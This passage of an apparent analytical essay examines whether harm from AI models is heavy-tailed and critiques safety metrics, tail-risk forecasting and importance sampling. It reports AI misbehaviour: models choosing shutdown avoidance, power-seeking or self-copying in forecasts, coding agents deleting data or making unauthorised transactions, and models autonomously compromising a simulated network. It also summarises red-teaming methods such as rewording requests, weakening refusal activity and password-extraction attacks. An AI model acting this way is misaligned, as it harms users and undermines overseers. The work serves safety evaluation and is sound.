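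Sexualised images of real people also cause harm that adds up across many images. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced such images on a mass scale. Each image may hurt one person badly, and the total harm grows with the number of people depicted. Some victims suffer far more than others, for instance when an image spreads through their school. But no single image can hurt millions of people the way a failure at a payment company can.

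Dollar losses barely reflect this kind of harm. Extortion and harassment made up 11% of the FBI's AI-related complaints but only 0.5% of the losses. The FBI also reports on sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, though those figures include cases that didn't involve AI. Victims under 20 filed more than 11,000 of the sextortion complaints and lost an average of $115, compared with about $2,400 for victims aged 60 or over. The younger victims' smaller losses don't mean they suffered proportionally less. Financial losses can therefore be heavy-tailed while distress is thin-tailed, so whether harm has a heavy tail depends on which we measure.

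Bounded harms can still occur all at once, because everyone who uses a particular model gets answers from the same software. A faulty update could make millions of conversations slightly worse on the same day. Harm would then be thin-tailed when measured per conversation, but possibly heavy-tailed when measured per update. In the CrowdStrike failure, one company's update similarly disrupted a great many other companies.

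### Agents raise the ceiling

A chatbot's answer does nothing until a person acts on it, which limits how much harm one conversation is likely to do. But an agent can act by itself, and one instruction can start a task that runs for hours with access to a company's files, email or payment system. The user may not check any of the steps, so at worst the interaction could destroy roughly everything the agent can reach.

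This makes the inheritance argument much stronger for agents. If companies give agents access to their systems, the stakes will vary with company size, which is heavy tailed. Maillart and Sornette's inference about thieves also applies to agents. Once inside a database, an agent may need only one command to delete or copy ten million records, the same as for ten.

Mistakes can also grow as a task continues. Sornette and colleagues model an accident as a series of safety barriers that may fail, with the damage multiplying at each failure. If each barrier fails one time in five and each failure makes the damage ten times as large, then damage ten times as large is five times rarer. This gives a power law with α = 0.7, even though no single step is unusual. An agent that acts on its own earlier errors could produce the same pattern. For example, it might misread a file, change a setting as a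 result, and then change a hundred other machines to match. Nobody has yet measured whether agents' errors multiply like this.

AI agents can get far into a network. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

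The tests hurt nobody, so they add no data to any loss distribution. They are evidence of how much harm a single task could do, since a model can now do in one task what used to require a skilled team, at least under those conditions. They don't measure how often criminals will get such a model to attack a real company, or how much they will take.

The ceiling also depends on permissions, which people can change. Suppose losses from an agent start at $100 and have α = 1.1, so the average is $1,100. Only 0.6% of losses would exceed $10,000, but if the company limits what the agent can spend or destroy in one task to that amount, the average falls to about $470. This assumes the limit holds. An agent that can start a hundred tasks of $10,000 each could cause $1 million in losses, far more than the company intended to allow.

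### The catastrophe that hasn't happened

The largest possible harms are missing from all of these records. For cyberattacks, Henderson and colleagues extended their power law to an event 100 times as large as the biggest one between 2020 and 2024. They expect such an event about every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. That averages $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion a year, much less than the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025.

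But this is the contribution of only one size of event. If the power law continued, an event ten times as large would be only five to seven times rarer, so it would add between 1.4 and 2 times as much to the expected annual loss, and the next size up would add still more. When α is below 1, the expected loss depends mostly on how large we think the largest possible event is, and we can't learn that from past losses.

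Human extinction is the extreme case. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. If we treat that as a 5% chance that eight billion people die, the expected toll is 400 million deaths. Even if only one hundredth of this risk came through an interaction with a deployed model, rather than through other routes such as a laboratory accident, the expected toll from interactions would be four million deaths, far more than any record of AI incidents contains. On these assumptions, harm per interaction is extremely heavy tailed, and almost all the expected harm comes from an event that hasn't occurred.

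Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject the use of such numbers. There are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a rate, and no well-tested theory from which to derive one, so the estimates rest on forecasters' judgment. If the true probability were one in 10,000 instead of the 5% used above, the expected toll would be 500 times smaller, and no loss data could show which figure was closer.

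Others object to multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, because anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can then dictate the result, however unlikely the disaster is. This is a good objection to acting on a chance of one in a trillion, but a much weaker one to acting on a chance of 5%, which most people would take seriously in any other context.

Theoretical models still require a guess. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a system that does no harm until some quantity, such as its computing resources, crosses a critical threshold, after which the damage jumps. The damage has a heavy tail under certain assumptions, including assumptions about how the quantity varies and how fast the damage grows beyond the threshold. Perrier has no data on either.

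Leaving the catastrophe out also means guessing that its probability is close to zero, and experts have underestimated the risk of rare disasters before. According to Sornette and colleagues, the nuclear industry's own safety estimates implied about one damaged reactor core in the history of nuclear power, even under cautious assumptions, but there have been between three and five. For events that cost more than $1 billion, the standard models predicted a rather thin tail and underestimated the frequency by a factor of about 100.

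Nuclear engineers could at least compare their estimates with past accidents. Nobody can do this for extinction, so it seems better to report its estimated probability separately, along with who estimated it, than to add it to the losses people have already suffered. In a combined total, a small change in one person's guess would outweigh all recorded frauds and deaths.

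## What happens to average safety scores if harm is heavy tailed?

If a few cases cause most of the harm, a model's safety depends mainly on how it behaves in those cases. But the safety scores that AI companies publish mostly measure how often a model's replies break a rule in a test.

### How a safety score works

Companies publish these scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Testers collect prompts on a subject such as self-harm or weapons and send each one to the model. A second language model classifies each reply as following or breaking the company's policy. The score is the percentage of replies that follow the policy, and the violation rate is the remaining percentage.

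OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model in this way. Here are the violation rates for five of its 13 categories:

| Category | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.4% | 4.1% |
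| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% |

The October version failed seven times as often on harassment as on sexual content involving minors, but it may not have done more harm through harassment. Failures within a category also count equally, so a vague description of a bomb and a working design lower the score by the same amount if both break the policy.

The rates in the last row, which fell from 73% to 7%, come from the deliberately difficult tests mentioned earlier. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, so the 73% doesn't mean that ChatGPT used to mishandle three quarters of conversations about mental health. If cases this hard made up one in 1,000 conversations, and the model never failed in the others, a failure rate of 7.4% on the test would correspond to 0.0074% in ordinary use.

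OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for its own tests, which also cover the actions a model takes as an agent. OpenAI moved to harder prompts because models were close to full marks on the older ones. Hard prompts help find weaknesses and check whether a new version has fixed them. But a prompt is hard because models tend to fail on it, whether or not the failure does much harm.

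An average over several subjects is even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single prompts than its predecessor, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A combined score would rise or fall depending on how many prompts the testers wrote about each subject.

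### Half the violations and five times the harm

Suppose model A breaks policy in 1% of its replies, and each violation does one unit of harm. Model B breaks policy in 0.5% of its replies. One in 1,000 of its violations does 10,000 units of harm, and the rest do one unit each.

Suppose models A and B each give a million replies. A has 10,000 violations and does 10,000 units of harm. B has 5,000 violations, five of them severe, and does about 55,000 units. B does about 5.5 times as much harm as A, even though its violation rate makes it look twice as safe.

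A test would probably not reveal this. B has only five severe violations per million replies, so a test of 1,000 typical prompts has about a 0.5% chance of producing one. The testers would need about 600,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They could use fewer if they already knew which prompts were likely to cause severe failures.

### Why severity weights don't solve the problem

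Graders could instead estimate how much harm each violation does, and the testers could report the average harm per reply. This is the right thing to measure, since B's true average is 0.055 units and A's is 0.01. But no test with 1,000 prompts can produce an average close to B's true one. In 99.5% of such tests, B would commit no severe violation, and its average would be around 0.005, an eleventh of the true value. In nearly all the others, one severe violation would raise the average to about 10, or 180 times the true value.

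Model B's average is fairly easy to estimate because its violations have only two levels of severity. The average stabilizes once a test includes a few hundred severe violations. If severity instead follows a power law, larger and larger violations keep appearing as the test grows.

If the smallest violation does one unit of harm, the largest of n violations typically does about n^(1/α) units. With α = 1.5, the largest of 1,000 violations does about 100 units, which adds 0.1 to the average. The largest of a million does about 10,000 units, which adds 0.01. For α between 1 and 2, most of the error in the average comes from whether the sample happens to include a few such extreme violations, so the error shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). At α = 1.5 this is one over the cube root of n, so making the average ten times as precise takes 1,000 times as much data.

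| Tail index α | The error shrinks with the | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Square root of n | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | Cube root | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | Sixth root | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 1.1 | Eleventh root | About 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

The French cybercrime complaints had an α of about 1.2, so the third row is plausible. Testing would also take many more prompts than the table's n, which counts only violations. At a violation rate of 0.5%, it takes about 200,000 prompts to collect 1,000 violations. If α is 1 or below, the true average is infinite and more data won't help.

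### Do models with equal error rates make equally bad errors?

Models A and B are invented, and real models with similar violation rates might also have violations of similar severity. Wang (2026) examined this for factual mistakes in *ERRORQUAKE*. Wang gave 10,000 questions on subjects such as law, history and finance to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A trivial imprecision scores 0.5, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented statute or court case scores 4.

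Wang describes the tail with a measure called b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. It is the slope of the exceedance curve when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A smaller b means a heavier tail. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity, and if b is 0.5, about three times rarer.

The 21 models make 210 pairs. Using scores based on human consensus, 85 of these pairs had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that didn't overlap. Using the judge models' scores alone, 31 did.

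The study's main example is less convincing. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, with a b of 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. Given its lower b, we would expect DeepSeek to make many more severe errors, but in Wang's counts from a subset of 4,000 questions, both models made about 4,260 errors per million questions at level 3 or above. Ministral made more errors at level 2.5 or above.

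This seems to be because the method chooses a separate starting level for each model and measures the slope only from there. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope starts at level 0.5 and Ministral's at 2.5, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. When Wang used the same starting level for every model, 22 to 38 pairs remained distinguishable at levels from 1.5 to 2.5, but only two did at level 3.

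Counting the severe errors directly gives a clearer answer. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-4-Maverick got similar shares of the questions wrong (55.8% and 55.4%), but Gemma made 371 errors at level 3 or above, while Llama made only 107 at level 2.5 or above. The confidence intervals for their slopes overlap despite this gap. Some of the gap could come from the scoring, because the second judge often failed to return a score for the smaller models' answers. But 58 pairs of models with similar error rates had significantly different rates of errors at level 3 or above, which is fairly good evidence that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are, at least on factual questions.

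Severe errors also often differ in kind from mild ones. Three human raters classified the errors in a sample of 519 answers. Failures to recall a fact correctly made up 71% of the mildest errors and 14% of those at the severe end, while fabrications rose from none to 39%. A company could therefore lower its error rate a lot by correcting wrong dates while hardly reducing the number of invented court cases.

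The study doesn't establish that harm is heavy tailed. A stretched exponential fitted the errors best for 13 models, a power law with a cut-off for four, a plain exponential for four, and a pure power law for none. Wang calls a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than an exponential over these nine levels, but acknowledges that a scale with a maximum can't support any claim about harm beyond that maximum. If we took the scores as literal amounts of harm, the worst error would be only eight times as bad as the mildest, and the worst 1% of errors could account for at most 7.5% of the total.

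Earthquake magnitudes work differently, because each extra point means about 32 times as much energy. Each point on the severity scale might similarly multiply harm by some factor k. The tail index α would then be b divided by the base-10 logarithm of k. If k is 10, DeepSeek's b of 0.655 gives an α of 0.655 and, unless harm has a ceiling, an infinite mean. If k is 3, α is about 1.4 and the mean is finite. We can't determine k from the grades alone.

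The slopes are also unreliable. After the nine levels were merged into five, the models' new ranking by b barely correlated with the old one (0.16). A human rater checked 340 answers that the judges had put at level 2 and found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5.

Wang also tried to use the slope to predict severe errors, and reports that the attempt failed by the criteria set in advance. Wang extended each model's slope on easy questions to estimate how many errors at level 3 or above the model would make on hard ones. Only four of the 21 estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, and the other 17 were all too low. The slopes on easy and hard questions were about the same on average, but models made more errors at every level on the hard questions, and nobody could have predicted that increase from the easy ones.

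All of these errors occurred in a test for which a language model wrote the questions, some of them as traps. An invented court case scores 4 whether a student dismisses it or a lawyer files it. The study therefore provides no evidence of realised harm, though it makes model B more plausible.

### Averaging only the worst cases

If ordinary averages give too little weight to the worst cases, we could use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only those cases. At the 95% level, CVaR is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases.

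*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to 11 language models' replies to 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three judge models rated each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The paper combines the four ratings so that the total rises if any of them does, then takes a logarithm to spread out the scores near the top. The worst 5% is about 45 replies per model.

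The last column here is calculated from the other two:

| Model | Average score | CVaR (worst 5%) | Share of the total from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

For the models and prompts that Abhishek and colleagues tested, someone who looked only at the averages would have missed very little. In their main results, CVaR ranks the 11 models in the same order as the average does, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and those two differ by only 8% in CVaR. The best and worst models differ 14-fold in their averages but only fivefold in CVaR. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their tails.

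The best model also has the most concentrated score, with more than half of its total coming from 45 replies. This may again be only an effect of rarity, since its worst replies scored better than the worst replies of any other model.

How far apart the tails look depends heavily on the logarithm. Before taking it, the average for the worst 5% ranged from 0.772 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.998 for Llama 3.1 405B, a difference of less than 30%. Abhishek and colleagues say that only the order of their scores is meaningful, and that the scores aren't calibrated to real harm. But CVaR is an average, so it is meaningful only if the distances between scores are too. Another reason for caution about the ranking is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored best, was also one of the three judges.

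A more basic limitation of CVaR is that a heavy tail can make it infinite or very slow to estimate. For a power law with α above 1, CVaR equals the threshold for the worst 5% multiplied by α/(α − 1). If the smallest harm is one unit, CVaR is about 22 units at α = 1.5 and 167 at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below, it is infinite, like the ordinary mean, although testers would still calculate a finite number from any sample. Even when the true value is finite, the estimate converges as slowly as the ordinary average because both include the same extreme cases.

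### Other ways to summarise harm

Several other measures could replace or accompany the violation rate. Here is what each would give for the two invented models if we somehow knew their true distributions:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average harm per reply | 0.01 units | 0.055 units |
| 99.9th percentile | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.2 units | 1.1 units |
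| CVaR, worst one in 100,000 | 1 unit | About 5,000 units |
| Replies that do over 1,000 units, per million | 0 | 5 |

CVaR at the 5% level, which is the average harm among the worst 5% of replies, is exactly 20 times the overall average for both models. This is true whenever fewer than 5% of replies do any harm, because the worst 5% then contains all of the harm, so CVaR at this level adds no information to the average. CVaR for the worst 100,000th of replies distinguishes the models, but a test would need 100,000 replies to have even one in that group, and millions for a stable estimate.

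A percentile, or quantile, is the level of harm that a given fraction of replies stay below. It is finite however heavy the tail is, and a single extreme case hardly changes it, but it does not reflect how severe the harms above it are. The 99.9th percentile is the same for A and B, and would stay the same if B's severe violations caused ten million units of harm each.

An exceedance rate is the fraction of replies at or above a fixed level of severity. It works with an ordinal scale, because graders only have to decide whether a reply reaches that level, and it is never infinite. But to estimate B's rate of severe violations to within about 20%, testers would need about 25 violations, which would take about five million replies. An exceedance rate also doesn't show how far the worst cases go beyond the chosen level, so it is better to report rates at several levels, which gives a few points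 on the exceedance curve.

OpenAI has published rates like these for misbehaviour by its coding agent, Codex. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had two models redo the final step of each with simulated tools, and graded the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
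|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% |
| Level 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | 53% |

Level 3 flags, which marked the worst behaviour, fell by about half. They made up fewer than 1% of all flags, so a single rate for all flagged tasks would have fallen by 30% and would not have shown the larger drop. With so few level 3 cases, though, the true reduction at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

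These levels don't measure losses either. Level 4, which neither model reached, is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, so it depends on what the model was trying to do. An agent that carelessly deleted a company's only copy of its records would presumably get a 3, the same as one that uploaded a single private image to an unapproved service.

Testers can also report separate scores for different kinds of harm, so they don't have to decide how many unauthorised purchases are as bad as one data leak. OpenAI does this for agents in simulated workplaces. With instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, GPT-6 Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from 0% to 0.3%. The two increases may well be due to chance, but the instructions didn't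 appear to reduce leaks, which matters to a company that cares mainly about them.

Dividing the results this way leaves fewer cases for each kind of harm. Astra took no destructive actions in this test, but even zero failures in 500 tasks, for example, would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%. The results also don't show how heavy the tail is within each category, because an unauthorised $20 order counts the same as an unauthorised $200,000 transfer.

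### When a violation rate is good enough

Companies have good reasons to keep using the violation rate. About 10,000 prompts are enough to estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, no matter how heavy-tailed severity is. A language model can do the grading, so a company can rerun the test on every new version and see within hours whether something has got worse. The company also doesn't need to put a value on a suicide or get people to agree on a nine-level severity scale.

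It also works well if severity has a low upper limit. If no violation does more than ten times as much harm as any other, a model with less than a tenth as many violations must do less harm in total. When the difference is smaller, the model with the lower violation rate would still usually do less harm, because average severity can't vary much between models.

Even if severity is heavy tailed, the violation rate can rank models correctly. If two models' violations are equally severe on average, the one with fewer violations is safer, and including severity in the score would only add noise. Average severity could often be similar across models if, as the inheritance argument suggests, severity depends mainly on the user's circumstances and not on the model.

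Violation rates are misleading when models differ in how severe their violations are, as models A and B do. A heavy tail alone doesn't make them misleading. The factual errors Wang counted suggest that real models differ in this way. The Codex results are only weak evidence of such a difference, since a 30% reduction at every level would also roughly fit the data.

The violation rate is probably all we need for rude replies or wrong answers to trivia questions. For an agent that makes payments, we also need to know how much its mistakes cost, because one could cost a thousand times as much as another unless the agent's owner limits both the size and the number of its payments.

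## Can tests on thousands of prompts predict failures among billions?

To estimate how much harm a model's worst failures will do, a company first has to know whether they will happen. Tests before release usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send deployed models billions of prompts a day. If a model fails once in a million prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of showing no failures, but a billion prompts would produce about 1,000.

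Larger tests soon become too expensive. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million replies. Researchers have therefore tried extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test, or deliberately making failures more common and then adjusting the estimate to account for the increase.

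### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A test that sends each prompt once can't distinguish a prompt that fails once in 100 attempts from one that fails once in a billion, because both will probably pass. Testers can estimate a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a failure on a given attempt, by sending the prompt many times.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests were plain questions with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew at least one harmful reply from five small open-weight models:

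| Model | The single most likely reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the replies, and even a very good judge will make mistakes in 10,000 replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of the requests would get at least one false alarm. Its error rate must have been lower than that, because otherwise Olmo's figure would have been at least 63%. If the judge makes mistakes equally often for every model, false alarms can explain at most about 18 percentage points of each figure, so most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models is real.

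When elicitation probabilities vary this much, a few prompts can cause most of the failures at scale. Suppose that out of 100,000 prompts, ten fail one time in ten and the rest fail one time in 10 million. If people send each prompt once, we expect about one failure, with a 99% chance that it comes from one of the ten. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would probably include none of them.

Failures can also come from prompts that are all fairly safe. A million prompts that each fail once in 100,000 attempts would produce about ten failures if each were sent once.

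### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues, uses the riskiest prompts in a test to estimate how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). A chance of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a chance of 1% has a score of −1.5, and a chance of 50% has a score of 0.4.
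3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
4. Extend the line to the fraction of interest, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the factor is a half. If the worst of 100 prompts typically fails once in 100 million attempts (10^−8) and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (10^−4), the forecast continues like this:

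| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | One in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | One in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | One in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | One in 10 |

The trend suggests that somebody among the first 100,000 users will find a prompt that makes the model fail one time in ten. A company that stopped testing at 1,000 prompts might instead conclude that the model almost never fails.

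The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows a distribution with one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which arises when the tail is roughly exponential far enough out. An exponential tail plots as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. So they assume that the scores have a thin tail, even though the probabilities behind them can differ by many orders of magnitude.

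### How far off were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to get the answer from four other Claude models. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they defined the elicitation probability as the chance that the model would write one particular sentence containing the answer, because this can be calculated without sampling replies.

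For comparison, they also fitted a lognormal to all of the test prompts instead of a line to the top ten. The errors here are converted from averages on a logarithmic scale:

| Forecast | Typical error, top ten prompts | Typical error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Fraction of prompts above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
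| Chance of at least one bad output | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The average error was 50-fold, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must have pushed up the average. Many of the probabilities were also tiny. A forecast of one in 10^25 for a prompt whose true chance is one in 10^30 counts as a 100,000-fold error but makes no practical difference. When the test had 900 prompts and the larger set had 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

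Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key word from the answer. This is closer to what a real user would see, and the forecasts were more accurate, typically off by a factor of about 1.5. In some cases, no test prompt produced the key word more than half the time, but a prompt in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

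They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, some of which made the model a medical or sales assistant, and asked it questions with two possible answers. When no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad answer, their forecast for the worst instructions was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the lognormal forecast. It's unclear how well these results apply to agents, because choosing between two answers is very different from taking an action.

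None of these forecasts went beyond a 5,000-fold increase in the number of prompts, and the largest sets, of 500,000, reused the same 100,000 prompts. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### When the test misses the dangerous prompts

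Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, mathematically derived the sources of error in these forecasts. With ten prompts in the fit, the method tends to predict a worse outcome than occurs, which is the safer error. The exception is when the test happens to miss a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the others.

Suppose 0.15% of prompts use an attack that usually works. A test of 100 prompts has an 86% chance of missing the attack, while 2,000 live prompts have a 95% chance of including it. A line fitted to the other prompts contains no information about the attack.

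Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately created this situation by giving a small model a secret password, telling it never to reveal the password, and mixing a few specially optimised attacks into a large number of weaker ones. In one illustration, the worst prompt was forecast to have a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the true figure was 93%.

They then trained the model so that its failures would be easier to forecast. At first this often backfired, because a model can become more predictable by failing more often. After they blocked any change that would make a prompt riskier, the squared error of the forecast fell about 60-fold, or about eightfold before squaring. The worst prompt also became far less likely to make the model fail. But they tested the model on new passwords and the same kinds of attack, so the experiment doesn't show that the training would help against new kinds.

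The assumption of an exponential tail can also fail. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, using four measures, including reply length and toxicity. Three of the four seemed to have an upper limit, so a straight line would overestimate the extremes. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the economic cost of failures may have a heavier tail than anything they measured, in which case a straight line would tend to underestimate the extremes.

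### Making failures common, then correcting for it

If a model rarely fails, testers can study an unsafe version of it that fails often. Importance sampling is the standard way to use those results to estimate how often the original model fails. It weights each harmful reply from the unsafe version by the original model's chance of writing that reply divided by the unsafe version's chance.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful replies, A and B, and otherwise the model refuses:

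| Reply | Chance, original model | Chance, unsafe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.009% | 30% | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.001% | 20% | 0.00005 |
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | Not needed |

A hundred replies from the original model would almost certainly all be refusals, while a hundred from the unsafe version would include about 30 of A and 20 of B. Their weights add up to 30 × 0.0003 + 20 × 0.00005, or 0.01. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the original model's true chance of a harmful reply.

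The method underestimates the risk if the unsafe version rarely gives a harmful reply that accounts for much of the original model's risk. Suppose the original also gives a third harmful reply, C, 0.09% of the time, but the unsafe version gives it only once in 100,000 attempts. C accounts for 90% of the real risk, but a sample of 100 replies from the unsafe version will almost always miss it, so the estimate will be about a tenth of the true value.

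Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by weakening the pattern of internal activity that leads a model to refuse. They kept each version close to the original by blending the two, or by letting the unsafe version write only the start of a reply. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

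Angell and colleagues used the savings to test how much wording matters. A language model rewrote 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of answering a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance of answering the riskiest rewrite. The exact size of that jump is doubtful because they could check their estimates against only 10,000 direct samples, far too few to confirm a one in eight million chance. Still, a test that uses one wording per question could easily miss a wording that gets a harmful answer.

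Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was much easier than predicting the worst case in real use, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and a random split would put rewrites of the same request in both.

Pernice and Aranguri reduced the number of samples further by using a series of models between the unsafe version and the original. For example, suppose a model halfway to the original complies with a request 40% of the time, one 60% of the way complies 10% of the time, and one 70% of the way complies 2.5% of the time. Compliance falls fourfold with each 10-point step, so three more steps give about 0.04% for the original. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and it also beat importance sampling. They tested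 how well each method identified requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts, so the 30-fold reduction may not apply to estimating exact probabilities.

Researchers can also apply importance sampling to the prompts. Kim and colleagues gave language models maths problems from templates with about 100,000 variants each and found that failures clustered on a few variants. On one template, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Sampling the error-prone variants more often and weighting the results reduced the number of runs they needed by a factor of up to 156. But a template defines every possible variant in advance, and nobody has such a list of what people might ask a chatbot.

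### A tail measured in tokens

Sampling harmful replies from an unsafe version of a model requires access to that version or to the model's internal workings, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models. Kim and colleagues' method needs only prompts and replies, but it depends on templates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also uses only prompts and replies, without a template. It tests ten open-weight models and two commercial ones for runaway replies, which waste computing power.

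They start with 1,000 random prompts and find the length that a tenth of the replies exceed. They then make small changes to the prompts behind those replies, keep only the changed prompts whose replies are still that long, and find the length that a tenth of this new group exceed. Only 1% of the original prompts would produce a reply of that length. Each further round goes ten times deeper into the tail. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3,700 prompts were enough to give these estimates (a token is a word or part of a word):

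| Fraction of prompts | Length of reply |
|---|---|
| 10% | At least 878 tokens |
| 1% | At least 1,719 tokens |
| 0.1% | At least 8,118 tokens |
| 0.03% | At least 20,000 tokens |

Unlike the studies of harmful replies, this one measures severity on a scale with equal units, tokens. If the lengths were exponential, each tenfold drop in the fraction would add the same number of tokens. The first drop adds about 840 tokens and the second about 6,400, so the tail looks heavier than exponential over this range. The data come from a single run, though, and a very long reply costs money but usually hurts nobody.

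The estimates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generate them by picking 40 tokens with a formula based on a small language model. When they based the formula on a different model, the fraction of prompts that made one NVIDIA model run past 20,000 tokens fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. They warn that their figures aren't estimates of how often this happens in real use.

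### Checking a forecast against real traffic

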